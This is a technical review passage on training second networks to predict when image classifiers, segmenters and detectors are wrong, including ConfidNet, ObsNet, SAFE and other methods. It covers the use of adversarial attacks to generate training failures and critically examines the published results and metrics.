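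| Dataset | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 59.7 | 38.2 | 47.3 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 45.5 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| SVHN | 48.6 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

On MNIST and SVHN, the estimator trained on held-out images did worse than softmax confidence, which needs no second network. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the classifiers were right on more than 97% of them, so a tenth of the images would contain fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, a tenth of the images would contain about 1,700 errors and the other nine tenths about 2,000. With similar numbers of errors, the estimator trained on held-out images did slightly better than the one trained on the rest.

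*Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) sets aside about 10,000 images for the estimator. At their test accuracies of 95.4% on SVHN and 90.8% on CIFAR-10, the classifiers would make roughly 460 and 920 errors on that many images. A larger held-out set would contain more errors, but it would leave fewer images for training the classifier.

### Giving errors more weight

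Engineers can also multiply the loss on each error by a fixed weight. In the example with 500 errors, a weight of 99 would make the errors together count as much as the 49,500 right answers. Networks train on small batches of examples, and filling half of each batch with errors has the same effect on average. One pass through the right answers then repeats every error 99 times, so the estimator may memorize those 500 images.

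Weighting doesn't add any information about which answers are wrong. If the classifier has a probability *p* of being right on an input and errors have a weight of *w*, the output that minimizes cross-entropy is

p / (p + w(1 − p))

With a weight of 10, a prediction with an 80% chance of being right gets a score of 0.29, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.47. The weight lowers both scores but doesn't change their order.

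Luo and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this closely. They rejected answers with a score of 0.5 or lower and tried five weights:

| Weight on errors | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 51.6 |
| 5 | 2.98 | 2.14 | 52.1 |
| 10 | 55.52 | 53.96 | 51.5 |
| 15 | 94.52 | 94.94 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 99.52 | 99.74 | 51.5 |

As the weight rises, the estimator goes from accepting almost everything to rejecting almost everything, without ever getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

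A more elaborate scheme, the class-balanced loss, raised AUROC to 65.6%, but the improvement probably came from some other difference in the setup. The loss weights each group in proportion to 1/(1 − βⁿ), where n is the number of examples in the group, and Luo and colleagues set β to 0.999. Even a model with 99% training accuracy would make 12,000 errors on ImageNet. For any n that large, βⁿ is practically zero, so errors and right answers would get almost equal weights.

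### The steep slope loss

Luo and colleagues' own remedy changes the shape of the loss. Their estimator outputs a number z, which should be positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The loss first squeezes z into the range from −1 to 1 by computing s = z/(1 + |z|). It is then

- exp(−α⁺s) − exp(−α⁺) for a right answer
- exp(α⁻s) − exp(−α⁻) for a wrong answer

where α⁺ and α⁻ set the steepness of the two curves. (The published formula has the signs of s the other way around. That would push right answers toward negative scores, contrary to the paper's own description, so it is presumably a misprint.)

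The main experiment uses α⁺ = 1 and α⁻ = 3. At z = 1, a right answer has a loss of 0.24 and a wrong one 4.4. The loss stays below about 2.4 for a right answer and 20 for a wrong one, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. A few mislabeled images therefore can't dominate the training.

The steep slope loss raised AUROC to 73.7%. The estimator rejected 38% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. Out of 50,000 images, it rejected about 3,100 wrong answers and 5,200 right ones, so most of the rejected answers were right. Accuracy among the accepted answers rose from 83.9% to about 88%.

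This is a large improvement over the other losses, but it doesn't show that the second network was worth training, because Luo and colleagues did not test softmax confidence on ImageNet. In Corbière and colleagues' experiments, softmax confidence had an AUROC of about 86% on CIFAR-100. If it did nearly as well on ImageNet, it would beat every estimator in the comparison.

It is also unclear why the other losses did so badly. Luo and colleagues blame overfitting to the many right answers, but the other estimators may have learned too slowly. The researchers trained each estimator for only one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate, and the steep slope loss produced gradients about twice as large as cross-entropy did. They did, however, tune the training settings for cross-entropy and focal loss. On CIFAR-10, where squared error on TCP already worked, the steep slope loss made almost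 no difference (AUROC of 92.2% against 92.1%).

Their AUPR with errors as the targets is best ignored. On ImageNet, it is 10.3% for the steep slope loss, although a random ranking would score about 16%. An estimator with an AUROC of 73.7% should do better than random here too, so they may have sorted the scores in the wrong direction for this measure.

### When can a second network beat the model's own confidence?

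Even when the primary model makes plenty of errors, a second network helps only if the primary model's confidence misses some information about which answers are wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the gap between a real selective classifier and a perfect ranking into five parts: unpredictable labels, a classifier too weak for the task, ranking errors, small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Of these, a trust estimator can most directly reduce ranking errors when the primary model is frozen. Rescaling the confidence does little to reduce them, because the system still accepts the same answers first.

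*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan et al., 2025) analyzes when a second model can improve on a first model's estimate of its own loss. A classifier's output probabilities already imply such an estimate. A classifier that gives "healthy" 0.70 and "tumor" 0.30 will have a cross-entropy loss of 0.36 if the tissue is healthy and 1.20 if it contains a tumor. Weighting these losses by the classifier's probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.61, which is the entropy of its output. If predictions are instead scored as right or wrong, the classifier's estimate of its chance of being right is its softmax confidence.

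Their answer depends on multicalibration, a stricter version of calibration introduced in 2018. A classifier's confidence is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within each group as well as overall. Groups such as "images from the new scanner" and "images with faint staining" can overlap, but some allowed rule must be able to pick out each group from the available information.

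For example, suppose a clinic's classifier gives 1,000 images a confidence of 0.9. Half come from an old scanner and half from a new one:

| Scanner | Images | Softmax confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 0.90 | 490 | 98% |
| New | 500 | 0.90 | 410 | 82% |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 90% |

The confidence is calibrated overall but not within either group. It also gives all these images the same score, so it can't rank them and its AUROC is 0.5. An estimator that can recognize the scanner and has learned the two accuracies would output 0.98 for the old scanner's images and 0.82 for the others. This would raise AUROC to 0.72, and if a clinic accepted only the old scanner's images, the error rate among accepted images would be 2% instead of 10%.

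Gollakota and colleagues prove that this connection is general. Any loss predictor that improves on the classifier's own estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, and any such failure makes an improvement possible. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies the result to right-or-wrong scoring, where the algebra is short. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let s be the softmax confidence, and let g be the estimator's score. The estimator's advantage is the amount by which it reduces the average squared error:

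advantage = average of (r − s)² − average of (r − g)²
= 2 × average of (g − s)(r − s) − average of (g − s)²

The average of (g − s)(r − s), denoted V, measures a failure of multicalibration. It is positive when the classifier tends to be right more often than its confidence implies on inputs where the estimator raises the score, and less often where the estimator lowers it. Since the last term can't be negative, the advantage is at most 2V, so there can be no advantage if V is zero. If V is positive, moving each score a fraction V of the way from s to g guarantees an advantage of at least V². In the scanner example, the estimator changes every score by 0.08, and V and the advantage are both 0.0064.

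The theorem is about squared error, and an estimator can reduce squared error by correcting uniform overconfidence without changing how predictions are ranked. It can rank them better than the model's confidence does only if the miscalibration differs between inputs, as it does between the two scanners. If the confidence is multicalibrated for every group that the estimator can distinguish, no ranking based on the same information can be expected to beat ranking by confidence.

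A well-trained primary model may leave little for a second network to correct. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that multicalibration over a rich enough set of groups also implies a low loss, while ordinary calibration does not. In Gollakota and colleagues' experiments, training a loss predictor worked better when the primary model's multicalibration error was larger. Similarly, Risk Advisor's results were best on primary models whose own uncertainty scores were poor.

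### Where the second network's advantage comes from

An estimator can gain by using information the primary model already uses to correct a pattern in its predictions, such as overconfidence on faintly stained tissue. It can also gain from information the primary model never received or didn't use, such as which scanner took the image.

Internal features may contain unused information, but reading them doesn't guarantee an improvement. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) finds that most feature-based detectors measure how well the features separate the classes. The classifier's final layer already uses this separation to compute softmax confidence, so combining such a detector with softmax confidence adds little. The paper's own method, CANARY, removes the features' main directions of variation and measures how far the remainder is from the remainders of known examples of each class. It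 then combines this distance with softmax confidence. CANARY needs no second network, but it needs held-out data to choose the weight between the two scores.

A trust estimator needs examples of failure for either kind of gain. A record of which scanner was used helps only once the estimator has learned that the classifier fails more often on one scanner than on the other. Small groups often contain too few errors to show this reliably. At 99% accuracy, a group of 100 training images contains one error on average. A group on which the classifier is twice as likely to fail contains two on average, but about 26% of ordinary groups also contain two or more by chance. An estimator that searches thousands of possible groups will therefore find many false patterns.

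Corbière and colleagues say ConfidNet is limited by the number of available errors, and suggest generating more artificially, for example by aggressively altering the training images. They had already proposed borrowing from adversarial training in their 2019 paper.

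## How can attacked inputs stand in for missing failures?

An attack can make the primary model misclassify an image it had classified correctly, without changing the correct answer. The clinic's 9,400 correctly classified tissue images could supply thousands of extra errors without new labels from a pathologist. Engineers freeze the primary model, attack labeled images, run the model on the altered versions and record which answers are now wrong. The trust estimator then trains on these failures as well as the ordinary ones. After training, both networks receive unaltered images.

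Failures made this way are plentiful but artificial. No real tissue sample contains the pattern that the fast gradient sign method adds, so an estimator might learn to recognize that pattern and still miss the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

### ObsNet

*Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) used attacks to train a trust estimator for driving scenes. The primary model, SegNet, performs semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. The estimator, ObsNet, predicts the probability that SegNet's class is wrong for each pixel. SegNet has no class for animals, so any class it assigns to a pixel showing a zebra is an error. ObsNet can therefore flag unknown objects as well as ordinary mistakes.

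ObsNet has the same design as SegNet and starts from a copy of its weights. It receives the image, SegNet's output and, through direct links called skip connections, features from several of SegNet's layers. ConfidNet is much smaller and uses features from only one place, near the end of the encoder.

ObsNet trains with binary cross-entropy on every pixel. The target is 1 if SegNet's class is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the trust score is one minus ObsNet's output.

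During training, a masked version of the fast gradient sign method alters part of each image:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(gradient of SegNet's loss) · mask

The mask is 1 inside a randomly drawn shape and 0 elsewhere. Suppose three of the image's color values are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80, their gradients have the signs +, − and +, and only the first two values lie inside the shape. With ε = 0.02, the attack changes those two to 0.52 and 0.28 and leaves the third at 0.80. SegNet then labels the altered image, and ObsNet learns from the pixels that SegNet mislabels. Those pixels may not match the shape exactly, because SegNet also uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it.

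Even with attacked inputs, errors were scarce in Besnier and colleagues' training data, so they also multiplied the loss on each error by two or three. In principle, engineers can generate enough failures to balance the correctly and incorrectly predicted pixels.

### How much do the attacks help?

Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet on three sets of street scenes containing objects absent from SegNet's training data. For CamVid OOD, they pasted one animal, such as a penguin or a giraffe, into each of 233 photographs. StreetHazards has computer-generated scenes with 250 kinds of strange object, including dinosaurs and UFOs. BDD-Anomaly has real photographs in which the unknown objects are motorcycles and trains, so its creators removed every image containing them from the training set.

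The table gives FPR95 in percent, where lower is better. Ordinary mistakes and unknown objects both count as errors.

| Method | CamVid OOD | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.4 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| ConfidNet | 60.9 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ODIN | 60.0 | 61.3 | 60.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 56.2 | 51.7 | 60.3 |
| MC Dropout | 49.3 | 45.7 | 61.1 |
| ObsNet without attacks | 54.2 | 50.1 | 62.4 |
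| ObsNet with attacks | 44.6 | 44.7 | 60.3 |

The deep ensemble consists of three segmentation networks trained from different random starting points, and its uncertainty score is the entropy of their average prediction. ODIN needs no second network, but it slightly perturbs every image at test time.

Training on attacked inputs takes ObsNet from worse than MC Dropout to better on all three datasets. Its lead is nearly five points on CamVid OOD but only about one point on the other two. On BDD-Anomaly, it ties with the deep ensemble and beats softmax confidence by just three points. AUROC scores there are also very close, at 82.8% for ObsNet, 82.6% for MC Dropout and 82.3% for the ensemble. Besnier and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so the order of these three methods on real photographs is uncertain.

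It is also unclear what they count as a false alarm. They describe errors as the targets, which would mean that catching 95% of the wrong pixels on CamVid OOD also flags 44.6% of the right ones. But their AUPR values, mostly above 94%, are too high for these AUROCs unless right pixels are the targets. If FPR95 also treats right pixels as the targets, the system accepts 44.6% of the wrong pixels when it accepts 95% of the right ones. The comparison between methods is fair either way.

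The attacks improve results by 9.6 points on CamVid OOD, 5.4 on StreetHazards and 2.1 on BDD-Anomaly. The animals pasted into CamVid OOD images have sharp edges and don't match the lighting around them, and an attacked patch also differs abruptly from its surroundings. The motorcycles in BDD-Anomaly were photographed in the street, so they lack these abrupt differences. This might explain why the attacks helped least on that dataset, though the experiments don't test it.

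ObsNet's clearest advantage over MC Dropout is speed. ObsNet runs once per image, while Besnier and colleagues ran MC Dropout 50 times. They measured ObsNet as 21 times faster. Its speed advantage over the ensemble is smaller, because the ensemble's three networks take three passes and SegNet plus ObsNet takes about two.

ObsNet also did well on ordinary mistakes. On CamVid images without pasted animals, its FPR95 was 47.7%, compared with 52.2% for ConfidNet, 52.5% for MC Dropout and 61.9% for softmax confidence. However, the comparison doesn't include an ObsNet trained without attacks, so some or all of the improvement could come from ObsNet's larger network and its access to SegNet's features.

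With a more recent segmentation network, DeepLab v3+, ConfidNet's FPR95 on BDD-Anomaly was 64.5%, worse than the 60.3% for softmax confidence. Besnier and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of failures, since a more accurate network leaves ConfidNet fewer errors to learn from. ObsNet's FPR95 was 58.8%.

### Which parts of the design matter?

The location of the attack makes a large difference. Besnier and colleagues tried attacks that lower the probability of the predicted class and attacks that raise the probability of some other class, in each case on several kinds of region. These are the FPR95 figures on CamVid OOD, in percent:

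| Attacked region | Lower the predicted class | Raise another class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Scattered pixels | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| All pixels | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| All pixels of one class | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| Square patch | 47.4 | 45.5 |
| Random shape | 44.6 | 44.6 |

Attacking one coherent part of the image improves FPR95 by 7 to 10 points, while attacking the whole image improves it by only one or two and attacking scattered pixels doesn't improve it at all. Random shapes work best, but they can beat attacking every pixel of one class, such as all the road, by as little as a point. The exact shape therefore seems to matter less than having attacked and clean areas in the same image, which may teach ObsNet to locate errors.

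The headline figure of 44.6% is the best result in this comparison, which uses the same dataset as the main test, so it may slightly overstate ObsNet's performance. The step size ε needs less careful tuning. A value of 0.02 worked best on CamVid OOD, but ObsNet still performed reasonably well with much larger steps.

In separate experiments, all without attacks, the researchers changed or removed parts of ObsNet. Its FPR95 on CamVid OOD rose from 54.2% to 55.7% when it started from random weights, to 57.0% when it no longer received the image, and to 60.3% when a small network like ConfidNet replaced it. Removing the links to SegNet's internal features did the most harm, raising FPR95 to 81.3%, which is worse than the 65.4% for softmax confidence.

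Engineers could also train the primary model itself on attacked inputs, so that it makes fewer mistakes. When Besnier and colleagues did this, the share of pixels that SegNet labeled correctly fell from 81.8% to 73.9% on CamVid OOD, from 87.9% to 85.1% on StreetHazards and from 87.0% to 85.9% on BDD-Anomaly. Training a separate estimator avoids this loss because the primary model stays frozen.

Artificial failures can also come from generated images. In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) trained a network to turn label maps into realistic street scenes. They then added out-of-place objects to the maps, such as road signs in unusual locations, and used the resulting images to train an observer network to detect unknown objects and segmentation errors.

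Some newer methods don't train a detector. For example, *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) combines the confidence of a large general-purpose model with depth estimates.

### Attacking with labels alone

ObsNet's attack requires SegNet's gradients, so a hospital that rents its classifier couldn't use it directly. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* (University of Idaho, January 2025) uses RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted class.

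RayS looks for a direction in which a small change to the image makes the classifier wrong. Each direction moves every number in the image up or down by the same amount. A quick check discards directions that can't improve on the best one so far, and RayS searches each remaining direction by repeated halving. If the classifier is right at a distance of 0 and wrong at 0.08, RayS tries 0.04, and if that is wrong too, it tries 0.02. It can stop as soon as it finds a wrong answer within a chosen distance, which the Idaho researchers set at 0.03.

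The RayS attack was run on every correctly classified image in the held-out set of about 10,000. It succeeded on all of those from CIFAR-10 and 96.75% of those from SVHN, which brought the number of errors close to the number of correct predictions.

An attack that doesn't use gradients needs many more queries to the primary model. The fast gradient sign method needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it is fast enough to generate new attacks throughout training. RayS had a limit of 20,000 queries per image, so attacking 10,000 images could take up to 200 million queries. This matters most to the outsiders the method is designed for, since a commercial service may charge for each query or limit their number. The researchers generated each sample only once, before training, and point out that engineers with full access to the model could use a faster attack.

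Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels can also make more natural changes. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) edits images with a diffusion model and leaves fewer visible artifacts than older label-only attacks, with a similar number of queries. Such edits might give a trust estimator more realistic failures to learn from than pixel noise does.

### The soft label

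The attack needs only labels, but the rest of the Idaho method needs scores. Its second network starts with linear probes, single-layer classifiers that each predict the class from one layer of the primary model. A four-layer network then turns the probes' outputs into a trust score. The "white-box" version puts probes on several layers, while the "black-box" version uses only the primary model's final outputs.

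The training target, or soft label, also requires the probability of the correct class. It is

- TCP if the primary model is right
- −(1 − TCP) if it is wrong

Suppose the first of three classes is correct for two images, and the model gives them probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0). TCP, the probability given to the correct class, is 0.4 for both, although only the first answer is right. The soft labels are 0.4 and −0.6. Soft labels remove the overlap in TCP between right and wrong answers. They also still vary among right answers, unlike TCP divided by softmax confidence, which is 1 for every right answer.

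TCP is never above 1/2 for a wrong answer, so the soft label for an error is at most −0.5. The paper is therefore mistaken when it describes a soft label just below zero as a low-confidence error. The researchers also found that most soft labels were close to 1 or −1, so in practice the targets are nearly as coarse as right-or-wrong labels.

Replacing right/wrong targets with soft labels lowered sensitivity (here the share of right answers that the estimator accepts) by 0.12 to 0.17 and raised specificity (the share of wrong answers that it rejects) by 0.59 to 0.84. These changes may largely reflect the thresholds, which the researchers fixed at 0.5 for right/wrong targets but tuned on validation images for soft labels. When more than 90% of the training answers are right, most scores are likely to be above 0.5, so an estimator with an untuned threshold accepts most errors even if it gives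 them lower scores than right answers. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, hardly changed.

The same problem affects the test of attacked samples. The table shows how each measure changed when the Idaho researchers added these samples to the training data. Average precision here treats errors as the class to detect, as the AUPR figures for ConfidNet do.

| Dataset and version | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average precision |
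|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, black-box | Right/wrong | −0.04 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| SVHN, black-box | Soft label | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| SVHN, white-box | Right/wrong | −0.08 | +0.72 | −0.02 |
| SVHN, white-box | Soft label | little change | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | Right/wrong | −0.03 | +0.29 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | Soft label | little change | little change | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | Right/wrong | −0.09 | +0.49 | −0.04 |
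| CIFAR-10, white-box | Soft label | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The large gains in specificity occur only with the fixed threshold. With soft labels and a tuned threshold, the attacked samples change specificity by at most 0.04. Much like the error weights that Luo and colleagues tried on ImageNet, the attacked samples seem to lower the scores, so that a cutoff of 0.5 rejects more answers, without helping the estimator tell right answers from wrong ones. Average precision, which depends only on the ranking, fell in all eight comparisons, so the attacked samples made the estimator slightly worse at ranking errors below correct answers.

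The comparison with ConfidNet supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained ConfidNet on the same held-out images but without attacked samples. On SVHN, their black-box version scored 0.01 lower than ConfidNet on both AUROC and average precision. On CIFAR-10, its rate of accepting right answers was 0.05 higher than ConfidNet's, and its rate of rejecting wrong ones was 0.04 lower.

Kyle Lucke, one of the Idaho researchers, has since applied this kind of second network to segmentation and reported favorable results on two datasets (*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning*, 2026).

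### SAFE

Object detectors draw a box around each object they find and name its class. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, trained a small network to flag boxes that contain unknown objects, such as a bear that a driving system has labeled as a pedestrian.

They attack every training image with the fast gradient sign method and collect the detector's internal features for each box before and after the attack. The small three-layer network learns to tell the clean features from the attacked ones. Its target differs from ObsNet's because a box from an attacked image counts as an outlier even if the detector still names the object correctly, so the network never learns which of the detector's answers are wrong.

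SAFE takes its features from only four layers in a standard detector. In all four, a residual connection is followed by batch normalization. The residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. Batch normalization rescales each feature using its average and spread on the training data. If a feature averages 2 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 2.5 becomes 1 after rescaling, while a value of 5 from an unfamiliar object becomes 6. SAFE is meant to pick up unusually large values like this.

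The choice of layers had a large effect. For a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and unknown objects from the OpenImages collection, the four layers gave an FPR95 of 20.1%. Using all 60 convolutional layers gave 26.7%, and random sets of 16 layers that excluded these four gave 66.1% on average.

Wilson and colleagues compared SAFE with two kinds of rival. Some methods add a score to a finished detector, as SAFE does. The best of these measured the distance to the nearest training examples. Other methods retrain the detector, and the strongest was Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which creates artificial outliers among the detector's internal features. Wilson and colleagues also trained a version of SAFE on images with plain random noise instead of attacks. The FPR95 figures, in percent, are for a detector built on the same standard network:

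| Training images / source of unknown objects | Nearest neighbors | VOS | SAFE with noise | SAFE with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC / OpenImages | 55.7 | 51.3 | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| PASCAL-VOC / MS-COCO | 54.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| BDD100K / OpenImages | 44.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 | 16.0 |
| BDD100K / MS-COCO | 47.3 | 44.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 |

Trained on attacked inputs, SAFE beats VOS by a wide margin in three of the four tests. In the fourth, with PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, the two have the same FPR95, but SAFE's AUROC is lower (80.3% against 88.7%). With a newer, transformer-based detector, SAFE's FPR95 for PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages fell to 9.0%, compared with 66.0% for the best alternative.

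Random noise works almost as well as the attacks. Using it raises SAFE's FPR95 by three or four points, but SAFE still beats VOS in three of the four tests. Most of SAFE's advantage must come from something other than the direction of the attack, most likely the choice of layers. Noise also makes SAFE easier to use because adding it requires no gradients, although the method still needs access to the detector's internal features.

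These tests show that SAFE can recognize unfamiliar objects, but they don't show that it can predict ordinary mistakes. The researchers removed every class the detector knew from the unfamiliar images, so every box the detector drew in them was wrong. SAFE isn't trained to flag mistakes on familiar objects, such as labeling an ordinary truck as a car. It can also miss unknown objects that resemble known ones. In one example, the detector labeled parts of an airplane as a truck and a car, and SAFE flagged neither.

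### Near the boundary, or like an unknown object?

One explanation for why attacks might help is that they show an estimator where the classifier's decision boundary lies, the point at which its answer switches from one class to another. The Idaho researchers argue that ordinary errors are too few to show this, and that attacked images supply the missing examples because they lie just on the wrong side of the boundary. In the toy tumor detector, for example, the attack moved z from 2 to −1, across the boundary at zero.

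If this is right, attacks that push an image just barely across the boundary should be the most useful. An estimator should learn little from random noise of a similar size, since noise rarely pushes an image across. Training on attacks should also help with ordinary errors, many of which lie just past the boundary. It shouldn't matter much whether the attack covers the whole image or only part of it.

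The other explanation is that an attacked patch, like an unknown object, causes unusual activity in the primary model's features, and the estimator learns to recognize that activity. If so, attacking a single region should work better than attacking the whole image, at least when the estimator has to locate the object. The exact direction and size of the change should matter less. The benefit should be larger for unknown objects than for ordinary errors, and training on pictures of real unknown objects should work better than training on attacks.

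Besnier and colleagues offer both explanations for ObsNet, but most of the evidence favors the second. Attacking a single region worked much better than attacking every pixel, and much larger steps still gave reasonable results. In SAFE, random noise worked nearly as well as an attack. SAFE's detector has already drawn a box around each object, so its second network doesn't have to find anything, which would explain why SAFE can perturb the whole image when ObsNet did better with a single region.

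A related method uses no second network. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (2022) attacks the uncertainty score of a dropout ensemble during training, and finds that this helps the ensemble detect unattacked out-of-distribution inputs.

The Idaho experiments are the most direct test of the boundary explanation because they measure only ordinary errors. Training on attacked samples didn't improve the ranking in these experiments, but that doesn't rule out the explanation. RayS could stop at any input within 0.03 of the original that the model got wrong, which may be well past the boundary, and the researchers chose the 0.03 limit after only a rough search.

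ObsNet could provide a better test. Besnier and colleagues had CamVid images both with and without pasted animals, but they measured the effect of the attacks only on the images with animals, which mix ordinary errors with unknown objects. If training with attacks also improves ObsNet's results on the images without animals, it must have learned something about SegNet's ordinary errors as well as about unknown objects.

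## Which kinds of mistakes teach a trust estimator most?

Attacks can produce far more mistakes than a good primary model makes, but an estimator might not learn the same things from these artificial mistakes as from ordinary ones. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2024) compared the two by training each estimator on one kind of error and testing it on every kind.

They took images that the primary model had not trained on from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and made nine versions of each collection. One is unaltered. Four have corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in color saturation. The other four have attacks:

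- PGD takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss.
- CW searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- Jitter adds random noise to the primary model's scores during the attack, which leads to a wider variety of wrong classes.
- PIFGSM is a relative of the fast gradient sign method that changes whole patches instead of separate pixels.

Each version keeps both the images the primary model still gets right and those it gets wrong. By default, every attack except CW can change a color value by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

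The primary model and the estimator were each either ResNet50, a convolutional network, or ViT, a transformer that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. There were three datasets, nine training sets for each, four pairings of primary model and estimator, and three runs of each combination, for a total of 324 estimators.

Each estimator has two outputs. One predicts whether the primary model's answer is right, and the other imitates the primary model by predicting the probability that it gives to each class. The loss is the sum of two parts:

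L = L_r + L_d

L_r is cross-entropy on right/wrong targets. L_d, the distillation loss, grows as the estimator's imitated probabilities move away from the primary model's. If the primary model gives a photograph of a dog 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the estimator learns to output "wrong" and to reproduce the 0.6 and the 0.4.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers flagged. An estimator that accepts everything scores 50%. A score of 70% is less useful than it may sound. An estimator that accepted 70% of right answers and flagged 70% of wrong ones would catch 420 of the 600 errors made by the clinic's classifier, but the clinic would also recheck 2,820 of the 9,400 right answers.

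The study has two versions, the 2024 preprint and Han and Zhang (2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The later version uses 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, and its scores are lower, so the two sets of scores aren't interchangeable.

### Do attacked images teach more than ordinary ones?

The table gives the preprint's results for a ViT estimator and a ResNet50 primary model. Each figure is the balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over all nine kinds of test image. The number in brackets is the number of errors in the training set.

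| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.7 (151) | 61.8 (773) | 73.3 (5,967) |
| Speckle noise | 67.9 (690) | 68.7 (1,889) | 73.9 (9,984) |
| Gaussian blur | 62.7 (149) | 65.0 (760) | 73.9 (8,013) |
| Spatter | 66.6 (222) | 66.4 (990) | 73.4 (7,042) |
| Saturation | 65.9 (240) | 65.8 (1,309) | 73.2 (8,187) |
| Jitter attack | 71.7 (338) | 67.2 (1,054) | 74.9 (7,591) |
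| PGD attack | 71.4 (447) | 67.5 (1,180) | 76.6 (9,009) |
| CW attack | 69.5 (487) | 66.4 (1,120) | 74.0 (8,102) |
| PIFGSM attack | 78.0 (1,613) | 73.6 (2,090) | 77.0 (11,226) |

Training on mistakes caused by the PIFGSM attack produces the best trust estimator on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this estimator scores about 12 points higher than one trained on unaltered images, and on ImageNet it scores about 4 points higher.

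Its advantage probably comes partly from the number of errors it produces. On CIFAR-10, PIFGSM produced more than ten times as many errors as the unaltered images did. The gain is smallest on ImageNet, where unaltered images already produce almost 6,000 errors. On CIFAR-100, speckle noise improved the estimator more than three of the four attacks did, and it also produced more errors than any of those three.

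The number of errors doesn't fully explain the results, however. On CIFAR-10, Jitter produced half as many errors as speckle noise but still led it by almost four points. On CIFAR-100, PIFGSM and speckle noise produced similar numbers of errors, yet PIFGSM led by five points.

These averages could overstate the benefit of training on attacked images, because four of the nine test sets are themselves attacked. The score on unaltered images is the relevant one for ordinary mistakes, and training on attacks clearly improved it on the smaller datasets. The estimator trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images averaged 65.7% over the nine test sets, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so it can't have scored above about 75% on any of them. The one trained on PIFGSM attacks scored 80.9% on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 70%, against 75.4% for PIFGSM.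 On ImageNet the maximum is about 80% and PIFGSM scored 78.9%, so the averages don't show whether training on attacks helped there.

The choice of training images also mattered less for a ViT primary model on ImageNet. All nine averages were between 70.6% and 73.3%, with unaltered images at 71.2% and PIFGSM at 73.3%.

Han and Zhang report that training on all three kinds of error together did slightly better than training on attacked images alone.

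### How much of the lesson comes from imitation?

In the preprint, removing the distillation loss from a ViT estimator trained on PIFGSM lowered its average accuracy from 78.0% to 58.2% on CIFAR-10, from 73.6% to 57.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 77.0% to 71.9% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 estimator learned very little from right/wrong targets alone, even with 1,613 attacked errors in its training data.

Imitation, like TCP, gives every image a graded target. Attacked images may be especially informative for imitation because the primary model's probabilities show which wrong class each one is close to. The experiment covers only estimators trained on attacked images, so it doesn't show whether imitation would help as much with ordinary ones.

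When the estimator was trained to predict only the primary model's chosen class, without the probabilities, its average accuracy was within one point of the full method's on every dataset. Someone who can see only the model's chosen classes could therefore use this training method, if they had a way to generate the attacked images.

### Why do small perturbations work better?

Han and Zhang trained estimators on PIFGSM attacks with limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 74.3% at the weakest level and 49.7% at the strongest, which is no better than guessing. Estimators trained on speckle noise also became less accurate as the noise grew stronger, although the two weakest levels gave nearly the same result.

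They say these results occur because slightly altered images lie closer to the primary model's decision boundary, which is consistent with the boundary explanation of why attacks help.

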